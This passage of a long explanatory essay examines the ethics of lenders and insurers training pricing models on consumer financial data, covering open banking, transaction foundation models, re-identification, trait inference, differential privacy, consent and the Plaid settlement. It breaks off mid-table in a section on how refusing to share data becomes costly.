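# The ethics of training credit and insurance models on consumer financial data

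## What financial data do lenders and insurers collect, and how does it become a price?

Lenders and insurers have to set a price before they know what a customer will cost them. A lender needs to estimate how likely a borrower is to stop repaying, and an insurer needs to estimate how often a policyholder will claim, and how much. For decades firms have made these estimates with statistical models, which they fit to the records of past customers and then apply to new ones. The records used to contain little more than an application form, a history of debts, or a driver's age and make of car, but they can now include nearly every payment a person makes.

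The ethical dispute covers both how firms collect financial data and how they use it. Few people open a bank account to help train a model, and their spending records reveal much more than a lender needs to know. Lenders and insurers then use the model's output to decide who gets a loan or a policy and on what terms. If they charge safer customers less, they must charge riskier customers more, and many of those riskier customers are already poorer. Critics argue that such models can reproduce racial and other discrimination even without data on race, and that firms often cannot explain the results. Defenders reply that better prediction lets lenders approve people they used to refuse.

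### Where the records come from

A bank gets its richest data from its own accounts and cards. Each payment leaves a record with a date, an amount, a merchant and a category code for the type of business, and these records make up a customer's transaction data. They normally show the total but not the items bought, so a bank can tell that a customer spent $96 at a supermarket, but not that half of it went on nappies. Banks with apps also log which screens a customer opens and which messages the bank has sent. An insurer's own records contain much less, mostly policies, premiums and past claims.

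Lenders report what each borrower owes and whether they paid on time to credit bureaus, known in Britain as credit reference agencies. The bureaus combine these reports and sell the resulting files back to lenders and others. A typical file lists loans and cards, limits and balances, missed payments, recent applications for credit and bankruptcies, but not purchases. Which?'s *How credit reference agencies make you the product* describes marketing services the bureaus also offer that draw on people's data, so one company can hold both a credit file and a marketing profile on the same person.

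Open banking lets a firm access an applicant's account at another bank. The applicant logs in to their bank and approves the request, and the lender receives months of transactions within seconds. The consent rules differ between the United States, the EU and the UK. Lenders call this alternative data because it comes from outside the traditional credit file. It gives a new lender roughly the same information that the applicant's own bank has.

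Data brokers gather personal data from public records, surveys, retailers and one another, add their own inferences and sell the result. *What States Can Do to Regulate Data Brokers* (2026), by the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, values the industry at nearly $289 billion in 2024. Brokers typically have no access to bank accounts. According to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here's what's in them* (2026), they estimate what a person earns, saves and is worth from where that person lives, what they have bought before and what similar consumers are worth. Some real card data does enter this market, though. CBS News has reported that American Express sells data through an analytics company called Wiland, and that Mastercard also sells data.

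### From a month of payments to a price

Nadia, an invented customer who works at a hospital, applies for a $5,000 loan on 1 July. She lets the lender read her current account, which held $180 at the start of June.

| Date | Payment | Amount | Category | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Hospital payroll | +$1,450 | Wages | $1,630 |
| 2 June | Landlord | −$1,150 | Housing | $480 |
| 5 June | Supermarket | −$96 | Groceries | $384 |
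| 8 June | Car insurer | −$118 | Insurance | $266 |
| 11 June | Electricity company | −$142 | Utilities | $124 |
| 13 June | Pharmacy | −$151 | Health | −$27 |
| 13 June | Overdraft fee | −$35 | Bank fees | −$62 |
| 15 June | Hospital payroll | +$1,450 | Wages | $1,388 |
| 19 June | Instalment lender | −$85 | Debt repayment | $1,303 |
| 24 June | Garage | −$640 | Vehicle | $663 |
| 27 June | Instalment lender | −$85 | Debt repayment | $578 |

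A model or a set of rules generates the category column. Bank descriptions are short, cryptic strings, so software sorts them by merchant code and by matching the text. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the price. If the software mistook a transfer from Nadia's sister for wages, Nadia's income would look higher than it is.

The lender then turns the lines into features, the numbers that go into the model. Nadia's wages for the month were $2,900, and 40% went to rent. She paid one overdraft fee and made two repayments to an instalment lender. A real lender would use many more months of data and perhaps hundreds of features.

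To decide how much weight to give each feature, the lender uses records of customers who borrowed some years ago. For each customer, it computes the same features as of the application date and records whether the person defaulted within twelve months. Training finds the weights that best separate those who defaulted from those who did not. Applicants the lender turned away have no outcome to record, so the model can only draw on people who got a loan. In logistic regression, a standard method, the weighted features add up to a score *s*, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts the score into a probability of default.

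Suppose that Nadia's credit file on its own gives a score of −3.18, which is a 4% chance of default. The lender then adds the June features, with weights invented for this example:

- regular wages into the account: −0.20
- an overdraft fee: +0.45
- rent above 35% of wages: +0.25
- two repayments to an instalment lender: +0.37

The score rises by 0.87 to −2.31, which raises the predicted risk from 4% to 9%. If the pharmacy had taken its payment two days later, after payday, there would have been no overdraft fee and the predicted risk would have been about 6%.

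To turn a probability into money, the lender calculates its expected credit loss:

**expected loss = probability of default × share lost × amount owed**

The share lost is below 100% because lenders usually recover something from people who default. If the share lost is 60%, the lender expects to lose 2.4% of the balance at a default risk of 4%, and 5.4% at a risk of 9%. On Nadia's $5,000, that is $120 or $270. The lender then adds its funding costs, its running costs and a profit. If those came to 11% of the balance, Nadia's rate would be 13.4% based on her credit file alone and 16.4% with the open banking data included.

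Actual loan pricing is more complicated than this. The balance shrinks as the borrower repays, and people who default stop paying interest as well as principal. Lenders also tend to sort applicants into a few bands and refuse everyone beyond some cut-off, so Nadia may well be rejected with a 9% prediction when she would have got a loan with a 4% one.

Insurers do a very similar calculation, except that the outcome in their training data is claims. The pure premium is the expected cost of a customer's claims, before expenses and profit:

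**pure premium = claim frequency × average claim**

If a group of drivers averages 0.05 claims per driver a year, at $6,000 per claim, each driver's pure premium is $300. At 0.07 claims, it is $420. Two extra claims a year per hundred drivers therefore raise the pure premium by 40% for all of them, including the great majority who will not claim.

Both formulas are forms of risk-based pricing, which charges each customer according to their predicted cost. Some firms also estimate how much a customer will accept before leaving, and charge accordingly. This is called willingness-to-pay pricing, or price optimisation in the insurance trade. It needs a different model to predict whether customers will leave, but that model can use the same records.

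### Training on a person's data and scoring that person

The lender can use Nadia's June payments in two ways. In July, it uses them to score her and set a price that only she pays. A year later, when it knows whether she kept up her repayments, it can add her record to the training data for its next model. Her record will then have a tiny effect on the weights of a model used to set prices for other people.

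Scoring a borrower and training a model on her data raise different moral questions. When a lender scores Nadia, she has asked for something, knows she is being assessed, and could refuse to share her account and try elsewhere. Training involves no request from her and no similar chance to refuse. It may happen after she has repaid the loan and closed the account, and it is often a secondary use of the data, since the bank collected most of it to run her account. On the other hand, training does nothing to her directly, and removing her or any other single borrower from a set of a hundred thousand would leave everybody's predicted risk practically the same. But the lender could not build the model without those borrowers, so the small effect of removing one does not show that training harms no one.

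A person can also be subject to only one of these acts. Someone who opened a first account last month gets a score based entirely on other people's histories. A customer who has never wanted a loan can still supply training data, and this kind of contribution matters much more for the newest type of model.

### Scorecards and transaction foundation models

The model that priced Nadia's loan is a scorecard whose features analysts chose by hand. Anyone with a copy can look up how much the rent counted. A transaction foundation model removes most of this manual selection. A firm trains one large neural network on many customers' event histories, without outcome labels, then adapts it to credit scoring, fraud detection and other prediction tasks.

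The London-based financial company Revolut has published an unusually full account of the customer data it uses to train models. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models trained on 26 million user records from 111 countries. The records, which the company calls anonymised, hold 24 billion events from a 25-month period between 2023 and 2025, an average of more than 900 per customer. As well as payments and transfers, the events include trading, navigation within the app and communications with customers. Each record also has a short profile, with details such as the customer's balance bracket, subscription plan and region, and the dates of milestones such as the first top-up.

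Training starts by splitting each event into tokens, much as a language model splits text. Each token combines the name of a field, such as "currency", with its value, and the model also receives the time of the event. Amounts go into percentile buckets, common values such as merchant category codes get a token each, and the free text of a payment description is split into word fragments. The software then hides individual tokens with a probability of 15%, entire events with a probability of 10%, and every value of a field for another 10% of fields. The network has to reconstruct the hidden parts from the rest of the history. Patterns in when a customer gets paid and how they usually shop help it fill in a hidden supermarket payment, so the task trains the network to capture habits and does not involve default.

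The network produces an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises one customer's history (1,024 numbers in the largest version). The numbers have no labels, and none is set aside for rent. For credit scoring, the engineers take past customers whose outcomes they know, again default within the first twelve months, and either fit a simple linear model on top of the embeddings or retrain a small add-on equal to 2–4% of the network's weights. The same network is also used to flag fraud, recommend products, and predict whether a customer will yield a gross profit or whether somebody who gave up halfway through a credit application will open a message inviting them back.

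The largest version beat Revolut's earlier task-specific credit-scoring model by 12.4% on ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. It improved PR-AUC, which measures how well a model picks out a rare group such as defaulters, by 130%. Revolut gives only relative figures, for commercial reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the new model is very good or the old one was poor.

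A more informative comparison is between the pre-trained network and the same medium-sized network trained from scratch on the credit task alone, without the 26 million histories. The pre-trained version did 13% better on PR-AUC. Since it beat the old model by 98%, the version without pre-training must have beaten that model by about 75%. So most of the improvement in credit scoring seems to have come from using a better network on the raw events of people with a known credit outcome, and a smaller part from pre-training on everybody else's data. This is one company and one task, and a 13% gain may still be worth a lot of money to a lender. But pre-training doesn't require loan outcomes, so it can include customers who never borrowed, and any case for using their records has to rest on the smaller gain from pre-training.

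In another experiment, Ostroukhov and colleagues gave the text of payment descriptions to a separate language model, and PR-AUC for credit scoring rose by a further 16%. The wording of a payment description evidently contains information about credit risk beyond the payment's amount and category.

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model from Visa that predicts the next transaction on a card, including the merchant and the amount. The paper reports that the model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's production systems and improved recommendation models by 104%, but it includes no test on lending. The Brazilian bank Nubank trains its model, nuFormer, on sequences of transactions, then combines the embeddings with the bank's existing hand-made features.

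### What insurers use

American car and home insurers have relied for decades on credit-based insurance scores, which use a person's credit file to predict insurance claims. These scores use much the same information as lending scores, such as late payments, balances close to the limit and recent applications for credit, but weight it differently because the model trains on claims instead of defaults. If drivers with credit files like Nadia's average 0.07 claims a year and other drivers average 0.05, a missed card payment can help to move her from the $300 premium to the $420 one, although it has no obvious connection with how she drives. Her purchases do not affect the score because the credit file does not record them.

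There is far less documentation of pricing based on itemised purchases. There is good reason to believe that insurers buy consumer data derived partly from shopping, but little public evidence that they set premiums based on the specific items people buy.

The best recent material on lenders and insurers buying personal data comes from more than 100 files that people requested from data brokers with the encouragement of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) examines the files from Acxiom, one of the largest brokers. Across the files reviewed, Acxiom had made predictions in more than 3,000 categories, including a person's alcohol use, their chance of being short of food, and how likely they were to respond to an offer to consolidate a student loan. One woman in Oregon received 58 pages about her income, jobs, education and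 spending, much of it wrong. The files also listed more than 100 Acxiom customers, because some new state privacy laws, including those of Oregon and Minnesota, require companies to name the buyers of personal data. These customers included GEICO and State Farm, two of the largest American insurers, and the banks Citi, JPMorgan Chase and US Bank.

A list of buyers does not show whether they wanted the data for marketing or for pricing. Acxiom describes its data products as tools for advertising, fundraising and customer service in its *U.S. Data Product Privacy Notices* (effective 1 June 2026). The company says the products contain no credit information, detailed financial information or specifics of a purchase, and that it does no profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

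The law gives some reason to think that the profiles in these files, at least, are probably sold for marketing rather than for setting premiums. Majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee explained in a 2013 report that Americans have detailed statutory protections when a business uses a credit report to decide on credit, insurance or employment, and far fewer when companies sell data for marketing. A broker that sold its profiles for setting premiums would risk taking on all the duties of a credit bureau.

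This is still the seller's account of what the buyers do. Acxiom's wording also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The company states in the same notice that its products contain nothing that reveals a person's health condition, yet the files included estimates of body mass index and of the chance that someone would get a mammogram. Presumably Acxiom does not count a guess about health as health information. Marketing can also affect prices. The Markup reports that the profiles in the project included a "lifetime value score" and a label for profit margin. A bank that sends its best offer only to households with high scores changes what people end up paying, even if it never calculates a price for any of them.

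In June 2024, Acxiom stated in its *U.S. Data Product Privacy Notices (archive)* that it collected identifiable purchases only by category, not by individual product. By June 2026 it was collecting product-level purchases for internal uses such as building modelled audiences, while still selling purchase data by category ("clothing", "electronics"). Under the newer notice, Acxiom may also use people's data to train new AI models. An insurer could therefore buy a profile containing predictions from models trained on itemised purchases without receiving the itemised records.

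## What can a model learn about a person from their spending?

When Nadia applies for her loan, the lender knows who she is, but the analysts who later train a model on her record may see only a customer number. Her privacy is at risk in both settings, but in different ways. Identification happens when someone works out who a nameless record belongs to. Inference happens when a firm predicts something a customer never disclosed, such as a disability, whether or not the firm knows her name. Leakage happens when someone who can use a finished model, but cannot see its training data, finds out what that data contained.

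A remedy for one of these harms often does nothing about another. Deleting names from a file, for example, makes it harder to identify people, but a lender reviewing a loan application already has the applicant's name.

### Picking one person out of card records

The best-known evidence on identification comes from *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015), a study of three months of credit card records covering 1.1 million people and 10,000 shops in one developed country. The records contained no names or account numbers, only a code for each customer and the shop, day and price of each purchase.

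For each customer, the researchers drew a few purchases at random and checked whether anyone else in the data had been to all the same shops on the same days. If no one had, they treated the customer as re-identified. In their example, a man called Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one record contains both visits, anyone who knows about them can find Scott's record and see everything else he bought.

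Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people. Also knowing the rough price of each purchase (between $5 and $16, for example) raised the share by 22% on average. A share of 90% can't rise that much, so most of the benefit must come when an attacker knows fewer than four purchases.

Blurring the data gave only limited protection. The researchers grouped shops into areas of 350, dates into 15-day windows and prices into wide bands. Four purchases then identified fewer than 15% of people, but ten still identified more than 80%. In the unblurred data, four purchases identified 93% of women and 89% of men, and 93% of people on high incomes and 88% of those on low incomes. How people divided their visits among shops best distinguished these groups.

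The test assumes an attacker who has accurate details of several purchases and knows that the person is in the data. Nadia's garage knows that she paid it on 24 June, but probably not where she bought her groceries. A data broker, or a friend who follows her on social media, might know more. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer objected in a 2016 comment in *Science* that established techniques can anonymise such a database, for instance by making every record identical to several others. De Montjoye and Pentland replied that those techniques fail on real records, which contain far more detail than the critics' synthetic example. Both sides could be right about different products. A bank can surely make payment records anonymous by removing enough detail, but a transaction foundation model gets its advantage from that detail.

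### Is Revolut's training data anonymous?

This matters for the Revolut model described in the previous section. Ostroukhov and colleagues call each record a "pseudonymised event history", then in the next paragraph call all of the data "fully anonymised". European law distinguishes between the two. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it doesn't cover anonymous data. Data is pseudonymised when nobody can attribute it to a person without additional information, such as a separate list linking customer codes to names. Whoever holds that list can still identify people, so for them the data remains personal.

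The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this distinction in September 2025, in a case about Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

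According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone. It may not be personal in the hands of a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that Deloitte, the recipient in this case, must have been unable to undo the pseudonymisation or to identify people by cross-checking other information. But the judges assessed the duty to inform people from the point of view of the agency that collected the data, at the time of collection, so the agency owed them that information even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation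 identically, so the ruling carries over to private firms. British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

Like the agency and unlike Deloitte, Revolut collected the data itself, and it presumably still runs accounts for most of the customers concerned. Even if it destroyed the list linking codes to names, it could compare a training record with its own ledgers to identify the customer. The model uses the time between events in seconds and the text of payment descriptions, whereas de Montjoye and colleagues needed only the shop and the day. Revolut also removed no outliers, and customers with unusual histories are the easiest to recognise.

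Revolut could reply that internal controls make such a comparison unlikely, and the legal test does consider only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. European data protection authorities were stricter in a joint opinion of 2014, which said that a copy with the names removed is still personal data if the firm keeps the original event-level records. Based on the published description, the records are probably "pseudonymised" rather than "fully anonymised", at least for Revolut. Four of the paper's authors work at the chip company NVIDIA. If NVIDIA received any of the records without a way to identify anyone, it could argue that they were not personal data in its hands. Revolut could not make that argument, and it would need a legal basis for training on the records.

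### Inferring what a customer never disclosed

*The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* (Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos, 2023) is the most detailed public study of what a model can infer about people from their spending. It uses open banking records from a British lender that makes small loans, typically £500 to £1,000, mainly to public sector workers. The lender reads applicants' bank accounts instead of buying a credit score. It supplied more than 180 million transactions from about 100,000 people who had applied over two years.

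The lender had recorded each applicant's age and sex, which researchers rarely get to see alongside bank data. Kim and colleagues derived three more traits from the accounts. They counted applicants as disabled if they received disability benefits, as carers if they received carer benefits, and as parents if they received child benefits. They also built more than a hundred features from the transactions, such as average spending on groceries, swings in the account balance and "burstiness", a measure of how closely purchases cluster in time.

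Next they trained models to predict each trait from the other information and tested them on applicants and months left out of the training data. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the ranking measure that Revolut used for credit scoring, on which random guessing would score 0.5. Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.

| Trait | Share of applicants | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
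|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 74% | 0.832 | 0.896 | 0.917 |
| Has a child | 37.5% | 0.824 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Has a disability | 8% | 0.796 | 0.885 | 0.864 |
| Is a carer | 2.5% | 0.895 | 0.945 | 0.918 |

These scores are high, comparable to those the same methods achieved for returned direct debits (0.884 with XGBoost), which are much closer to what a lender wants to know. But a model can rank people well and still be wrong about many individuals, especially when a trait is rare. The study's accuracy and average recall imply that, among 1,000 applicants, 80 of whom are disabled by the study's definition, the random forest would flag about 67 of the 80 along with about 210 other people. Roughly three in four of the people it flagged would therefore not be disabled by that definition. A firm acting on such predictions would expose some people's disabilities and wrongly label many others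 as disabled.

Kim and colleagues also report which features the XGBoost models relied on most, and the top ones are often other personal traits rather than spending. For sex, having a child accounts for 61% of the total importance, and spending on fashion and beauty for 1.3%. For having a child, the top feature is being female, at 49%. For disability, it is being a carer, at 25%, with groceries at 3%, so the study doesn't show that grocery shopping reveals a disability. Importance scores can exaggerate one feature when several contain the same information, so removing the top one might reduce accuracy by much less than 61%. But the published results give no separate accuracy for ordinary spending without the other traits, so they don't show how well spending alone predicts these traits.

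A lender with open banking access doesn't need to predict disability when it can see the benefit payments that the study used to label people as disabled. An applicant who shares her account to prove her wages also reveals those payments. Prediction matters more for disabled people who claim no benefit, but the study counts them as not disabled, so its results don't show how well a model would identify them.

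#### Ranking applicants without the traits

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and AI for the Disadvantaged* (2025), a later version of the study, Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos ranked applicants as a lender might. They predicted two signs of financial trouble without using any protected characteristics, and used the predictions as stand-ins for creditworthiness. The simulated lender accepts the 20% of applicants with the best predictions, for instance those least likely to have a direct debit returned. Equal outcomes would mean that 20% of every group got a loan, but Kim and colleagues observed "substantial disparities for protected groups".

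Checking the variables one at a time would have given little warning that together they can reveal personal characteristics. In the same presentation, the number of returned direct debits has a correlation of only 0.09 with having a child, 0.05 with disability and 0.04 with being female, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Kim and colleagues also sorted applicants into five clusters without using demographic information. The largest cluster held 29% of applicants, and benefits made up a large part of their income. Practically everyone in it was a woman, compared with 74% of all applicants. A lender could therefore treat that cluster differently without looking at anyone's sex.

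The simulation does not show whether the disparities would be mistakes. The applications were too recent for the researchers to see who repaid, so they ranked people by predicted financial trouble instead of actual defaults. If the groups with lower acceptance rates would also have defaulted more, the lender's ranking might be accurate, and the dispute would be about whether accuracy justifies the disparities.

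The applicants were also unusual. They had chosen a lender that does not require a standard credit check, and they tended to be worse off than average: 67% were overdrawn at some point in most months, and 48% could not have absorbed an unexpected £100 bill in most months. Kim and colleagues regard this as partly an advantage, because lending models usually fit such people badly. But the accuracy figures can't be assumed to hold at a high-street bank, where income from benefits is rarer and spending patterns differ.

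Giving a personal view at a European Banking Authority workshop, Abildgren (2024) of Denmark's central bank praised the study as among the first solid evidence on the subject but noted that it shows correlations, not causes. This makes the study less useful to governments trying to prevent financial hardship. The limitation matters much less for privacy, because a model can reveal that somebody is a carer whether or not caring caused the spending pattern. Abildgren also pressed for concrete proposals, asking whether regulators should restrict the data available through open banking or prohibit certain uses of it. A restriction on the data would have to cover benefit payments, which a lender may need to see to count them as income.

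### Getting training data back out of a model

A trained model is a large file of numbers, and often nobody can recover a customer's payments from it. But models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. They feed the record to the model and check how confident the output is. Unusually high confidence suggests that the model was trained on that record. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a lender trained a model only on customers who had entered debt management, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person had entered debt management.

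Shokri, Stronati and colleagues demonstrated the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), partly on shopping histories. When the target model sorted shoppers into 100 types, about 94% of the people the attack identified as being in the training data were actually in it. With only two types, the figure was about 50%, no better than guessing. A credit model that outputs a single probability of default should therefore reveal relatively little. A foundation model that returns a thousand numbers about each customer gives an attacker more information to use, though how much this helps would need testing.

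Memorisation is worse, because the attacker recovers content they didn't already have. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained a small language model on emails from the energy company Enron and extracted real credit card and Social Security numbers from it. Payment descriptions sometimes include names and account references. A network that learns by filling in hidden parts of those descriptions could memorise some of them in the same way, whereas a scorecard with twenty weights has too few weights to store them.

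### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the main technical defence against leakage. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a result. Let D be a set of customer records and D′ the same set with one customer removed. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and S any collection of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

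**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]**

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller is stronger. Most practical systems add a tiny extra term, δ, to the right-hand side, to allow for very unlikely failures.

At an epsilon of 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so the lender was at most 2.72 times as likely to end up with its model if Nadia's record was in the data as if it wasn't. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her record was in the data, they can raise that to at most 73%, however closely they study the model and however much they know about other customers. If they started at 10%, they can reach at most 23%. At an epsilon of 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit, so a firm that advertises differential privacy without giving its epsilon has told people very little.

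The strength of a differential privacy guarantee also depends on what the firm counts as one record. If the firm protects each event separately, a person's protection weakens with every event they contribute, because the epsilons add up. With histories as long as Revolut's, an epsilon of 1 per event would give an average customer's whole history an epsilon of over 900. A bank that wants to protect its customers therefore has to define the guarantee for whole customers.

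The usual method of training with differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the model's weights at each step, then adds random noise. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of customers share. In the previous section's example, the lender's model added 0.45 to Nadia's score because she had paid an overdraft fee. It would have learned almost the same weight from everyone else's records, with or without hers and with or without differential privacy. The guarantee hides whether her record was used in training, but it doesn't protect her from a pattern that the lender learned from other people and then applies to her. For the same reason, it would not stop a model from inferring that she is a carer.

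#### The cost for small groups

The same amount of noise distorts statistics about small groups more than those about large ones. Suppose a lender publishes the number of defaults in each group of customers, with the standard noise for an epsilon of 1, which typically shifts the count by about 1.4. That changes the default rate by about a thousandth of a percentage point in a group of 100,000 customers, but by 7 percentage points in a group of 20.

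Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that training with differential privacy lowered accuracy most for groups that were already under-represented. A model that guessed people's gender from photographs was already less accurate for darker-skinned faces, and differential privacy widened the gap. The limit on each record's influence contributes to this, because unusual examples tend to have the most influence on the weights and so the limit reduces theirs the most.

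More recent results are mixed. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind took models pre-trained on other images and used private training only for the final adaptation. These models came within a few percentage points of the best non-private accuracy, and the medical classifiers showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones did. Training privately from the start still lowers performance considerably. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, this way with an epsilon of 2, and estimated that it performed about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

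None of these experiments involved lending, and the solution that worked for medical images may not work there. Berrada and colleagues could pre-train on images from outside the sensitive dataset. A bank has no comparable public collection of payment histories, so it would pre-train on its own customers' records, and private training in the final step would not protect those customers. If the bank trained privately throughout, predictions would probably become less accurate first for small groups such as carers, who made up 2.5% of the British lender's applicants.

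### When a pharmacy payment reaches an underwriter

Many people would object to an insurer reading their pharmacy payments even if a bank ensured that nobody could identify a training record or extract one from a model. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives the best-known account of why in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On her view, people who care about privacy usually want information to be shared according to the norms of the setting in which they gave it, rather than kept secret. A patient tells a doctor things they would not tell an employer, and the doctor can share them with a specialist without wronging anyone.

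Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject, sender and recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. When Nadia spent $151 at the pharmacy on 13 June, the pharmacist knew what she bought and owed her confidentiality. Her bank received the merchant's name and the amount so that it could move the money. If the payment record also reached an underwriter at a life insurer, the person or system that decides whether to insure somebody and at what price, the information would be the same, but the recipient and terms would be new. The underwriter would treat a record made to process her payment as evidence about how long she will live.

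Breaking existing norms counts against a practice but doesn't prove it wrong, since a new flow of information may serve the aims of the setting better than the old one. Using pharmacy payments to set premiums seems to serve the aims of medicine worse, because medicine works better when people buy what they need without worrying who will find out. If pharmacy payments raised premiums, some people would pay in cash and others might go without. The payments would also be poor evidence for the underwriter. The bank record doesn't list the items, so $151 could be for heart medication or for sun cream and nappies.

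Lenders and insurers can reply that they have always asked about spending. Mortgage lenders asked for paper bank statements long before open banking, and anyone reading them could see payments to a pharmacy. American life insurers ask medical questions directly and routinely check prescription histories with the applicant's authorisation. A lender that ignored an applicant's outgoings could easily lend them more than they can repay.

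The reply works well for rent and existing debts, which bear directly on whether Nadia can afford the repayments. *Through An App, Darkly*, by the British campaign group Privacy International, accepts that borrowers might expect a lender to look at their earnings and repayment history. It objects to the attitude, expressed by the head of the lending technology company ZestFinance, that "All data is credit data", and to models that consider things like how often someone calls their mother.

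The reply is weaker for the pharmacy payment, even when a lender could have seen it on paper. A loan officer with a paper statement added up the outgoings to see what was left, so $151 at a pharmacy counted the same as $151 anywhere else. A model compares Nadia with thousands of past borrowers, so it can give the pharmacy payment its own weight, and the lender can keep the record to train the next model. An insurer that asks a medical question also lets the applicant see what it wants to know and explain her answer, whereas Nadia would have no chance to mention the sun cream.

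Nissenbaum's theory has its own problem here because norms follow practice. If every lender reads every transaction for ten years, applicants will come to expect it, and the flow of data will no longer break any norm. She can answer that a settled practice may still work against the aims of its setting, but someone must then decide which setting a card payment at a pharmacy belongs to. If it belongs to medicine, the underwriter should not have it. If it belongs to banking, a lender checking what Nadia can afford has a fair claim to the amount, though not obviously to the name of the shop.

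## Is consent enough to justify the collection?

Firms usually answer these objections by pointing out that the customer agreed. Nadia logged in to her bank and approved the lender's request. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. If she really chose to show the lender her pharmacy payments, it matters much less that lenders didn't look at them in the past.

Consent can justify collecting financial data only if it is informed, specific, free and revocable. People must know what they are agreeing to and agree to it separately, not as part of a bundle. They must also be able to refuse without an unreasonable penalty and to change their minds later. The GDPR requires all four conditions and adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

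### Linking a bank account

Nadia presumably knows that the lender will see her wages and rent, but she may not have thought about what else it will see. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main American regulator of consumer lending, warned in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) that transactions can reveal medical conditions, financial vulnerability and substance abuse, and that customers may not realise what they are disclosing. In a 2019 Pew survey cited in the CFPB's explanation of its open banking rule (2024), 9% of American adults said they always read privacy policies, and 59% said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data.

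Better notices would help only so much. *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes a "transparency paradox": a notice short enough to read omits details that matter, and adding them makes it too long to read. Machine learning makes this worse because a lender may not know what its model will infer, and so may be unable to tell borrowers when it asks for their consent.

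Her approval isn't very specific either. A single click can cover scoring this application, monitoring her account until she repays, training the next model and advertising other products. The lender also receives whole statements when it might need only a few totals, such as monthly wages, rent and debt repayments.

It is harder to say whether she agreed freely. Needing the money doesn't invalidate her consent, just as needing an operation doesn't invalidate a patient's. It matters more whether she could get a similar loan without linking her account, and whether the lender insists on data it doesn't need. Under the GDPR, courts must take "utmost account" of the second question. On this test, a lender can defend asking for proof of wages but would struggle to defend making the loan conditional on permission to advertise.

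Nadia can disconnect the account whenever she likes, and the lender will stop receiving data about new payments. But it has already seen her June payments and set her price. Her click is reasonably good consent to an affordability check, but poor consent to almost any other use of her data.

### The Plaid litigation

A well-documented dispute about this kind of consent involves Plaid, an American company that connects apps to bank accounts. People who joined a payment app such as Venmo often had to link their bank, and Plaid supplied the screen where they entered their bank username and password. In a class action filed in federal court in California in 2020, users alleged that these screens copied the banks' logos and colours, making people think they were logging in to the bank itself. They also alleged that Plaid used the passwords to collect years of transactions, far more than an app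 needs to move money.

According to the users, their consent failed to meet two conditions. They didn't know that Plaid existed, so their consent could hardly have been informed, and they had agreed to link an account for payments, not to hand over their spending history. Plaid denied wrongdoing, saying that it disclosed its role and did not sell people's data.

In 2021 the judge dismissed some of the claims but let others go ahead, including invasion of privacy. Plaid then settled for $58 million, and the court approved the settlement in July 2022. Plaid also agreed to delete some of the transaction data, store less in future, and explain its role more clearly on the login screen. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the users had consented. But the case shows that much can depend on the design of one screen, and that years can pass before anyone complains, since the class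 covered people who had linked accounts as far back as 2013.

Many connections now send the customer to the bank's own login page, which addresses the alleged impersonation but doesn't narrow the request for data.

### When refusing becomes expensive

Even a clear consent screen may not leave people free to refuse. Scott Peppet, a law professor, explained why in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), using a result economists had worked out about thirty years earlier.

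Suppose an insurer has ten customers. The cheapest will cost it $100 a year, the next $200, and so on up to $1,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart and only needs to cover its costs, it charges everyone the average, $550. It then offers to charge anyone who shares their bank records exactly what they will cost. The five customers who cost $500 or less accept. The other five cost $800 on average, so the insurer has to charge them that much, and now the customers who cost $600 and $700 gain by sharing too.

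| Customers who have shared | Customers who are silent | Price for silent customers |
|---|---|---|
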